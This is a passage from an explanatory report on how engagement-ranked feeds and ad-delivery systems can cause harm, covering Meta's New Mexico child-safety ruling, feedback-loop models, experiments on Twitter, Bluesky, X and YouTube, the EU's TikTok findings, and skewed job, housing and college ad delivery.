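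The judge was also concerned about competition. The whole industry uses features such as infinite scroll, but Meta was the only company in court. Restricting Meta alone could damage its business, so the judge considered rules for such features a matter for legislators.

The order therefore prohibits one type of suggestion but leaves the proxy objective unchanged. The model can still calculate a 25% chance that the man will follow the gymnast, as long as Instagram doesn't show him her account. This ban is easier to check than a duty to weigh children's safety properly, since an inspector need only look for minors among the accounts suggested to adults. But the order doesn't prevent harmful matches of kinds it doesn't list.

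Torrez welcomed the judgment as "historic" but criticised the decades-old laws that still limit what the state can do, News From The States reports. Meta plans to appeal, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case*. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year clock on the restrictions stops until the appeal is over, so they would end later.

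### Meta's own restrictions

Meta says it was working on the problem before the 2019 report. It told Bloomberg Law that in 2018 it began to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. In 2021 it introduced technology that looks for warning signs, such as a teenager blocking an adult, and then prevents that adult from finding, following or interacting with teenagers' accounts. Instagram doesn't suggest these adults and teenagers to each other. In September 2024 it launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default and don't accept messages from strangers. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to change the settings.

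The 27% figure is from June 2019, a year after the first of these efforts began, so Meta's efforts up to then weren't enough. The later measures are more thorough, and Biedscheid wrote that Meta had made significant improvements during the lawsuit. But in its statements, Meta describes what the restrictions are supposed to do and gives no newer figure to compare with the 27%.

The 2021 approach depends on recognising suspicious adults, but some of the signs, such as being blocked by a teenager, usually appear only after the adult has contacted someone. He may also open a new account with no history. Teen Accounts avoid this weakness because they protect every teenager from every stranger, but they work only if Meta knows who is a teenager. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 when signing up gets an adult's settings. If a 40-year-old man claims to be 15, he gets a teenager's settings, and Instagram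 may then suggest 15-year-olds to him.

Judge Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but could do little about it because of a federal privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts what companies can collect from children under 13, including the data Meta would need to train software to recognise them. The judge adopted measures Meta had proposed, such as demanding proof of age from users who appear to be under 13, but called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

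Three weeks after the judgment, Meta reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia, not including New Mexico's. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) puts the cost at up to $18 billion over ten years. Most of the new rules concern when and how long teenagers use the apps. To limit contact with strangers, Meta (2026) says it will keep teenagers' accounts private by default, continue to restrict suspicious adults, and make it harder for those adults to find or follow teenagers. Newsday reports that Béjar called the settlement a "significant milestone" but warned against treating it as an "all clear". Child-safety advocates and some former employees have long regarded Instagram's safety features as largely cosmetic.

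In the states that signed the agreement, an independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years. In New Mexico, where the judge turned down the state's request for a monitor, Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year. The most direct test of whether the restrictions work would be to repeat the 2019 measurement of the share of minors among the accounts that Instagram suggests to suspected predators and among those it suggests to all adults. Meta's summary of the agreement doesn't mention repeating it.

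## How feeds that learn from engagement repeat and amplify harmful content

A single account suggestion can do serious harm, but feeds usually cause harm more gradually, by showing someone hundreds of similar posts that might each be harmless alone. In November 2026 European regulators accused TikTok of running such a feed, which the company denies. Experiments on several platforms have found that ranking by engagement changes what people see, but how it affects them is harder to determine.

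### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a feed has two kinds of video, sad ones and all the rest. After each round of 100 videos, the software works out what share of the videos the user finished were sad, and makes the same share of the next round sad. Let s be the current share of sad videos, a the fraction of sad videos that the user finishes, and b the fraction of other videos that they finish. Then:

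next s = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Mia's first round contains 10 sad videos and 90 others. She finishes 60% of the sad videos and 50% of the others, or 6 sad videos and 45 others. Sad videos therefore fill 6/51 of her next round, or about 12%.

Each round multiplies the ratio of sad videos to others by a/b, which is 1.2 for Mia. The ratio starts at 1 to 9. After 20 rounds it is about 38 times as large, and sad videos make up 81% of her feed, although her taste hasn't changed. For someone who finishes half of both kinds, sad videos would still make up 10% of the feed.

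Designers can slow the loop with exploration, which means filling part of each round at random to find out what else the user might like. If e is the random part and sad videos make up 10% of the catalogue, the rule becomes:

next s = (1 − e) × (share from the first rule) + e × 0.10

They can also set a cap, so that sad videos never fill more than, say, 15% of a round. Mia's feed would then develop like this:

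| Round | No limit | 20% random | Cap of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 22% | 16% | 15% |
| 10 | 41% | 20% | 15% |
| 20 | 81% | 23% | 15% |
| 30 | 96% | 24% | 15% |

With 20% exploration, meaning a fifth of the feed is filled at random, the share of sad videos levels off at about 24%. With 10%, the figure is about 51%. Exploration works less well for people who respond more strongly. If Mia finished 90% of the sad videos, her share would climb to about 61% even with 20% exploration, and the people who respond that strongly may include those who are already depressed. A cap on the share works however strongly someone responds, but the software has to recognise sad videos to apply it. Someone who watches 400 videos a day could also still see 60 sad ones under the cap.

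Boredom can also stop the loop. If the fraction of sad videos that Mia finished fell by two percentage points for every ten-point rise in their share of her feed, that share would stop growing at 60%.

Recommendations can also change users' tastes. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary of research at Facebook, models users who come to like recommended items slightly more if the items already suited them, and slightly less if they didn't. Even a mild drift of this kind continues indefinitely unless somebody intervenes. In simulations, harmful items made up a growing share of the recommendations for a user who initially had some liking for them, even when such items were rare in the catalogue. The effect was weaker when the recommender chose items more randomly.

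The Facebook researchers also ran a test on a real video recommender, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for users who consistently saw a lot of them. These users then saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%. The feedback loop had apparently promoted these videos more than was useful even for increasing engagement, the proxy objective.

### Repetition, escalation and amplification

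People use the phrase "rabbit hole" for several different things. Repetition means more of the same, such as a tenth dieting video after nine others. Escalation means the videos become more extreme, such as moving from salads to week-long fasts. Amplification means a feed shows more of something than another ranking would. If dieting videos make up 30% of a ranked feed and would make up 20% of a chronological one, the ranking amplifies them by 50%.

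Repetition, amplification and escalation can each occur without the others. Someone who follows only dieting accounts will get a repetitive chronological feed with no amplification. Mia's loop produces repetition, but it escalates only if she finishes more of the bleakest videos than of the milder ones. The same rule then increases the bleakest videos' share of the sad videos she sees.

Amplification doesn't always keep rising with engagement. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, which covered tweets from early 2023, found an amplification of −88% for tweets with no likes, so the ranking almost hid them. When the researchers sorted the other tweets into twelve groups by how often people liked them, amplification peaked in the fifth group, not in the group with the highest like rate.

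### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The company wanted people to see more from friends and family and to spend less time passively watching videos. It measured how meaningful interactions were by type and number. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like earned one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. A long argument in the comments could therefore earn a post far more points than likes from the same number of people.

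The newspaper reported that Facebook's researchers later found publishers and political parties turning to outrage because it drew comments and reactions. The documents are good evidence of what staff feared and what some parties told them. But Facebook had changed the feed for everybody, so the documents don't show how much angrier the change made the feed.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents than other posts. Mentioning opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. This explains why a system that rewards shares might promote hostility, but it doesn't prove that one did, because people who choose to follow hostile accounts will see and share hostile posts under any ranking.

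### What engagement ranking promotes

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared two feeds for the same people to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of which accounts they followed. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Users rated the tweets in random order, judging what each author felt, reporting how each tweet made them feel, and saying whether they wanted to see more like it.

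The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings in the chronological feed varied:

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or others' political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
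| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. A difference of 0.06 is barely noticeable.

The ranked feed made users feel more of every emotion in the survey. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since a platform benefits when users enjoy themselves and come back. Users barely preferred the ranked tweets overall and liked the political ones less, although Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking kept people on the site longer. This is direct evidence that ranking for engagement can promote posts that people would rather not see.

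Milli and colleagues also re-sorted tweets for each user by what that user said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

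Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the comparison covers a single moment. The chronological feed used as a baseline also reflects some of the ranking's influence, because people often follow accounts that the ranking once showed them. Milli and colleagues note that their method can't measure this longer-term effect.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, William Brady's team randomly gave 2,000 Americans one of three feeds. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see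 their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts.

The team wrote the ranking code, so it knew what the software was optimising. In the earlier study, nobody outside Twitter could be certain of this. But the team's feed only imitated those of the big platforms, and Bluesky's users lean left.

Feeds might also change what people write. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts, participants overestimated how normal such posts were, and this made them more inclined to write their own. If people acted on that inclination, even a chronological feed would contain more angry posts. But the Bluesky users didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared,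 so people may not act on it in front of a real audience, or the effect may take longer than eight weeks to appear.

### Effects on political attitudes

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether hostile posts change how people feel about the other party. The participants, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

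The extension changed nothing for the first three days. It then pushed flagged posts far down one group's feeds for seven days, which cut exposure to those posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds did not change.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees, so the true effects could be tiny or roughly twice as large as these estimates. The shifts are equivalent to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, according to the paper. While scrolling, people reported about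 five points less anger on a 100-point scale when the extension hid hostile posts and five points more when it added them. Neither difference in anger was detectable in the survey after the experiment.

The researchers chose which posts to move, so these results concern the posts rather than X's ranking. In the same data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but the flagged posts drew no more than moderate political posts. X's software might therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

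In their 2020 experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, academics working with Meta also looked for political effects during the US election. The chronological feeds changed the political content users saw, but didn't detectably change their polarisation or political attitudes. This is strong evidence about the effect of switching algorithmic ranking off, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching it on might have a different effect.

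In the summer of 2023 they asked 4,965 active American users of X which feed they normally used, and then paid each of them to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started with the chronological feed, switching the ranking on had several effects:

- 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.
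- Their policy priorities were 0.11 standard deviations more conservative.
- Their views on the war in Ukraine were 0.12 standard deviations more favourable to the Kremlin.
- Their engagement with X was 0.14 standard deviations higher.

Their party loyalty and their feelings about the two parties didn't change. Among the roughly 3,800 people who had started with the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these measures.

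The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking showed conservative posts about 20% more often, posts by political activists 27% more often, and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. If they switched it off again, they would still follow those activists and see their posts in the chronological feed.

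If a feed leads someone to follow accounts that encourage self-starvation, changing the ranking later will not remove those follows. The same mechanism applies to political accounts. A conservative opinion isn't a harmful output, though, and a feed's political slant could differ under another owner or in another year.

The people who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and may have differed in ways the survey missed. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for the differences they could measure, but they can't rule out that these users were easier to influence.

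### YouTube and the question of escalation

Many early accounts of rabbit holes claimed that YouTube led ordinary viewers to political extremism. Some researchers tested this with software that followed recommendations, but such a test can't separate the recommender's influence from what a real person would have chosen anyway. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube, notes that most audits started from selected videos and ignored users' histories.

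In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used real people's viewing histories to guide automated accounts. Four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead: one took the top suggestion beside each video, another picked from those suggestions at random, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

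On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, the opposite of what we would expect if YouTube were pushing people towards extremes. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content. The researchers ran 1,304 such sequences based on 125 histories, 93 of them from people with a mostly far-right news diet. They deliberately over-represented this group because it made up only about 1% of the sample. The gap also stayed about the same as the sequences went on.

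In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 videos, but they lingered on the homepage, especially for accounts with a long far-right history. In the model of Mia's feed, the share of sad videos would also shrink if she began to finish fewer of them than other videos. These results suggest that people can reduce such recommendations by changing what they watch, but this may be harder for someone whose low mood keeps drawing them to the same videos.

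The study compares what a person actually watched with what they would have watched by always following YouTube's recommendations. Real viewers choose from a list, and may pick the most extreme item on it. Their histories also include videos that YouTube recommended, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have watched without any recommender. The researchers gave every video from a channel the same political score, which would miss any shift toward more extreme videos within a channel. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube changed its system in 2019, so earlier alarm may have been justified.

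Other tests have also found little escalation. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an experiment on about two million Twitter users found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that the ranking amplified extreme groups. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes experiments in which people chose up to five YouTube videos in one session. Some saw suggestions that mostly shared the politics of the last video, while others saw an even mix, and the effects on polarisation were limited. This counts against the idea that a few slanted suggestions are enough to radicalise people, though such short sessions can't reproduce months of viewing.

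### Why these results can all hold

The experiments seem to conflict mostly because they measured different outcomes. The Twitter and Bluesky experiments measured the content of feeds and found more anger under engagement ranking. The Meta experiment measured lasting attitudes, which are harder to shift. The results can both be true if angrier posts make people angrier for a few minutes but don't change how they vote.

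The size and direction of the change to a feed also matter. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts and nothing else. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts, restores others from accounts the user already follows, and changes hundreds of unrelated posts, which dilutes any effect of hostility. It also leaves in place the list of followed accounts that the old ranking helped shape. These limitations may explain why the experiments that only switched off a ranking found no change in political attitudes.

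Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a ranking lowers the well-being of one user in 100 by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment with 5,000 people, half in each group, can reliably detect only average differences of about 0.08 standard deviations or more, so it would almost certainly miss the harm. On a platform with 100 million users, that harm would affect a million people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues sought out heavy consumers of far-right videos because such users are rare, but nobody running these experiments sought out people with depression or an eating disorder.

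Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect from switching X's ranking on or off. The ranking probably makes little difference to the average adult user's happiness over seven weeks. But we can't tell from this result how repeated videos about suicide or weight loss affect a vulnerable teenager on a different app.

### Distressing content and mental health

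In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of teenagers on Instagram. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then examined a sample of what they had seen on Instagram over three months. Of the teenagers surveyed, 223 said they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. What Meta's researchers called "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what those teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. The category included posts that displayed or judged bodies as well as posts about disordered eating, and most of it broke no rules.

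Meta's researchers stressed that they couldn't tell whether the posts made the teenagers feel worse or teenagers who already felt bad sought the posts out. A feedback loop could produce the gap from a modest difference in behaviour. If Mia had started with 3.3% of such posts and responded to them as she did to sad videos, their share would have passed 10.5% in the seventh round. Her dissatisfaction would then be a cause of the posts rather than a result of them. Even so, the feed would be showing the most such content to the people who feel worst after using it. An experiment could test whether showing some of them less of this content makes them feel better.

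The wider dispute is whether social media causes mental illness at all. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a commentary critical of court verdicts against Meta and YouTube, quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi says that some researchers see loss of control, withdrawal-like symptoms and continued use despite harm as grounds for calling compulsive use an addiction. Others consider the evidence weak because it relies on self-reports, researchers haven't replicated some findings, and many heavy users have no serious impairment unless they had problems beforehand. Nesi herself thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people but not for the vast majority.

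Techdirt presents this as a case against the lawsuits, but Nesi also argues that reserving the label "addiction" for severe cases strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. The average effect can be small even if a minority is seriously harmed. Addiction also concerns how much someone uses an app, and a person who spends 20 minutes a day on one could still have a feed full of videos about suicide. Evidence that most teenagers aren't addicted therefore doesn't show that such a feed is safe. A judge in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harm children psychologically, but that finding doesn't measure how much of the harm comes from the ranking.

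### The accusation against TikTok

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission accuses TikTok of violating the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It describes the same loop as the model, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful, especially for minors and vulnerable adults, when the content is about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

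The accusation is mainly about repetition. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately focused on videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. Officials said that one such video may be harmless, but that a chain of hundreds or thousands damages people's well-being. The investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design.

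They also concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work. The Commission says the company's "dispersion" software, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, is ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. In the model, resetting Mia's feed would return sad videos to 10%, but if she responded to them as before, they would be back at 81% after 20 rounds, which may explain why a refresh doesn't last. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want.

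TikTok called the European Commission's preliminary findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It also said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the findings, it could fine the company up to 6% of its annual revenue.

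*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, in which the company acknowledges that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. TikTok rated the remaining risk from this and related problems as medium, based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But those figures can't show whether TikTok limits repetition effectively through dispersion, which applies to videos it doesn't remove. The report also doesn't specify how much repetition dispersion allows.

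The Commission's evidence is also hard to assess because officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. Outsiders can't check how investigators chose the 20,000 videos, how quickly a feed narrowed, or how much sad content the same users would have seen under another ranking.

TikTok may have better evidence. Martin recounts the case of Chase Nasca, who had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide before he killed himself in February 2022, aged 16. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, Nasca's account was in a holdout group, the roughly 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. We can't tell from a single death what the feed caused. But if TikTok chose the holdout at random and recorded how its members were doing, it could compare them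 with the other 90% to test whether less repetition protects people. That test would be far larger than any that outside researchers have been able to run.

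## How ad delivery chooses who sees an advert

In 2019, Ali and colleagues found that nine out of ten people who saw a Facebook advert for lumber industry jobs could be men, even when the advertiser had asked to reach men and women alike. Like a feed, an advertising system selects for predicted responses, and a small difference in those predictions can become a large difference in who hears about a job, a flat or a college.

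### The auction

Meta's auctions go to the advert with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will click, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta's software choose the bid for each user, so Meta determines all three numbers and the advertiser sees none of them.

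Suppose a warehouse advertises for staff and bids 100 cents per click, and the quality score adds 0.5 cents to the advert's total value. The software predicts that 2.2% of men and 1.8% of women will click, so the total value is 100 × 0.022 + 0.5 = 2.7 cents for a man and 2.3 cents for a woman. Suppose the best rival advert is equally likely to be worth any amount between 2.2 and 2.8 cents. The warehouse wins whenever its advert is worth more, which happens in five-sixths of the auctions for men and one-sixth of those for women.

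If 600 men and 600 women each open the app once, 500 men and 100 women see the job advert. Men get five-sixths of the impressions (times an advert appears on a screen), even though men and women were equally eligible and their predicted click rates differed by only four clicks per thousand people. The employer gains very little, since it can expect 12.8 clicks, compared with 12 if the same 600 impressions had been split evenly.

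Competition can skew delivery even when the predictions are equal. Suppose everyone has a 2% chance of clicking, so the warehouse's advert is worth 2.5 cents per person, but shops selling to women raise the highest competing value for women to between 2.4 and 3.0 cents. The warehouse then reaches 300 men and 100 women. If it bid 125 cents, its advert would be worth 3.0 cents per person and would reach everyone.

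Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker suspected that an advert's budget could affect whether men or women saw it, after their adverts for science and technology careers reached more men than women, although women were more likely to click. Ali and colleagues tested this by running identical adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. An employer with little money may therefore reach proportionally fewer women without knowing it.

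### The first demonstration of skewed delivery

To isolate the effect of the platform's predictions, Ali and colleagues had to control for competition. They ran adverts at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, and changed only the content and the linked page. Rival advertisers and the mix of people online therefore affected all the adverts equally.

Facebook reported the gender of the people an advert reached and where they saw it, but not their race. The researchers therefore inferred race from location, using public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one group of media markets, such as Raleigh, and Black voters from another, such as Charlotte. They then counted views in the first group of markets as views by white people and views in the second as views by Black people. They left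 out the roughly 10% of views from elsewhere.

The team advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different images for each. In the most extreme cases:

- adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white
- adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female
- adverts for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black

The audiences for housing adverts differed little by gender, but the Black share ranged from about 51% for a cheap house to about 73% for a luxury rental. The researchers ran each housing advert twice, swapping the two groups of markets, in case people in one city preferred a certain kind of home. They didn't do this for the job adverts, so regional tastes may explain part of the racial gap there. Regional tastes can't explain the gap between men and women, because Facebook reported gender directly.

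Much of the skew came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the images of a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert partway through a campaign, the proportions of men and women seeing each advert reversed within an hour, although neither men's nor women's click rates had noticeably changed. The researchers then made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. All adult American users were eligible to see these adverts, but men made up about 60% of the audience for the "male" images and about 45% for the "female" ones. Since users couldn't see the images, Facebook's software was almost certainly analysing them and predicting who would be interested before anyone responded.

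The study covers adverts that the researchers wrote themselves, so it can't show how skewed the average job advert was. But it established that an advertiser can target everyone and still reach mostly one group, and that Facebook's own choices contribute to this. Facebook had said that the US housing department, which was suing the company, had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system caused discrimination.

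### Could qualifications explain the skew?

American law lets employers advertise to people with the qualifications a job requires. Facebook could therefore have argued that more men saw the lumber adverts because more men had done such work. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence by comparing pairs of jobs that require similar skills but whose workforces differ in their share of men.

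One pair of adverts was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where more than half were women. The two jobs require roughly the same qualifications, so a platform that selected viewers only by their qualifications should show both adverts to the same mix of people. The researchers also paired adverts for software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales jobs at a car dealership and a jeweller. They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn.

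On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce. For example, Netflix had more female engineers than Nvidia, and its advert reached a higher share of women than Nvidia's did. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was even barely significant.

LinkedIn's result is encouraging but inconclusive because the samples were small. In one run, the researchers could infer the viewer's gender for 474 Domino's impressions and 426 Instacart impressions. Of these, women received 49% of the Domino's impressions and 54% of the Instacart ones. With samples this size, the gap would have needed to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a moderate skew.

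These adverts used the "conversions" objective, so Facebook looked for people likely to act on them. When Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three runs for each kind of job still showed a significant skew. The advertiser's chosen goal therefore increased the skew but was not its only cause.

The paired adverts rule out qualifications as the main explanation, but not differences in interest. Women may be more interested in working for Netflix than for Nvidia, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. Even an accurate prediction hinders an employer trying to hire more women, because it directs the advert towards the sort of people who already work there.

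### Adverts for colleges

Education adverts may put the people who see them at risk. In the United States, for-profit colleges have been accused of targeting racial minorities, and studies link these colleges to higher debt and lower earnings. Black students make up 25% of their enrolment, compared with 14% at public colleges. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) checked whether Meta's software would reproduce this pattern.

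Researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted roughly half or more of their applicants. The targeted audiences were half Black and half white, and the adverts differed only in the college's name, its logo or campus photo, and the link. The for-profit advert reached a larger share of Black users in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

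The researchers then switched to images from the colleges' own advertising, which showed Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones. The gaps grew, from 7 percentage points to 11 in one comparison of Strayer University with Colorado State. The researchers also tested adverts for three universities whose marketing or recruitment had attracted legal scrutiny. One of these adverts, for DeVry, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

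Some of this may be due to how well people knew the colleges' names, which the method couldn't fully control for. Even so, a college that stopped targeting Black students could keep reaching them disproportionately, because the delivery software had learned from years when that college and similar ones did target them.

### Why hiding gender from the software doesn't work

One apparent remedy is to stop the software from using gender, age or race. Facebook tried a version of this with lookalike audiences, which are groups of users who resemble the people on an advertiser's source list. The advertiser sets the audience's size, between 1% and 10% of a country's population.

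In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over discrimination in housing adverts. Under a March 2019 settlement, Facebook created a modified tool called special ad audiences for housing, employment and credit adverts. The tool could not consider users' age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, postcode or the "interested in" field of their profiles, but it could still use their online behaviour.

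People's behaviour can reveal information, such as gender, that the missing fields would have contained. Suppose a platform has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and three habits, such as following a certain shop, are each found in 70% of women and 30% of men. If the habits are otherwise unrelated, 34.3% of women have all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 2.7% of men. No single habit reliably identifies women, but a search for people with all three returns 343 women and 27 men, a group that is 93% female, even though the software never used gender. Real systems can combine hundreds of such clues.

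Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested the two tools with lists of voters whose gender and age they knew. When the source list contained only women, the advert reached 96.1% women through the lookalike audience and 91.2% through the special ad audience. When the list contained only men, it reached over 99% and over 95% men. When the list contained only people aged 18 to 24, the people reached had an average age of 21.9 with both tools. The researchers also found that special ad audiences could be skewed by race, although they had to estimate this less directly.

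These results reflect both the choice of audience and the skew that delivery adds. For example, when the source list was half male, about 70% of the people reached in the lookalike audience were men. But delivery affected both tools, so it can't explain why the modified tool changed so little.

The same team then acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They used Facebook's employees as the source list, and the special ad audience consisted largely of men aged 25 to 34. Facebook had removed the fields as agreed, and Sapiezynski and colleagues didn't accuse it of breaking the settlement. The settlement restricted the software's inputs but didn't limit how skewed the result could be.

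### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department instead set targets for who actually saw the adverts. Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System for housing adverts in 2023 and later extended it voluntarily to employment and credit.

The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible share is the group's share of all the adverts that eligible users saw on Meta in the past 30 days. The delivered share is its share of this advert's impressions. Their difference gives the variance:

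variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

In the warehouse example, if men and women see equal numbers of adverts overall, the eligible shares are 50% each and the delivered shares are about 83% and 17%. The variance is ½ × (33 + 33) = 33%, so a third of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the eligible shares. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement required a variance of 10% or less for 91.7% of adverts by gender and 81% by estimated race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

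Once an advert is running, the system measures its variance and multiplies the bid up or down for each user to bring the shares closer together. The software that adjusts the bid receives an embedding that summarises the user, but not the user's race or gender. The embedding presumably contains enough related information for this purpose. The correlations that undermined special ad audiences are useful here because they help the system identify which users would reduce the skew.

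The system can correct the skew in who sees the warehouse's advert in two ways. Multiplying the bid for women by 1.22 raises the advert's value for them to 2.7 cents, so it reaches 500 women as well as 500 men. Multiplying the bid for men by 0.82 lowers the advert's value for them to 2.3 cents, so it reaches 100 of each. Both results have zero variance, but the second means 400 fewer men see the advert without any more women seeing it. Researchers call this levelling down, and the settlement doesn't prohibit it.

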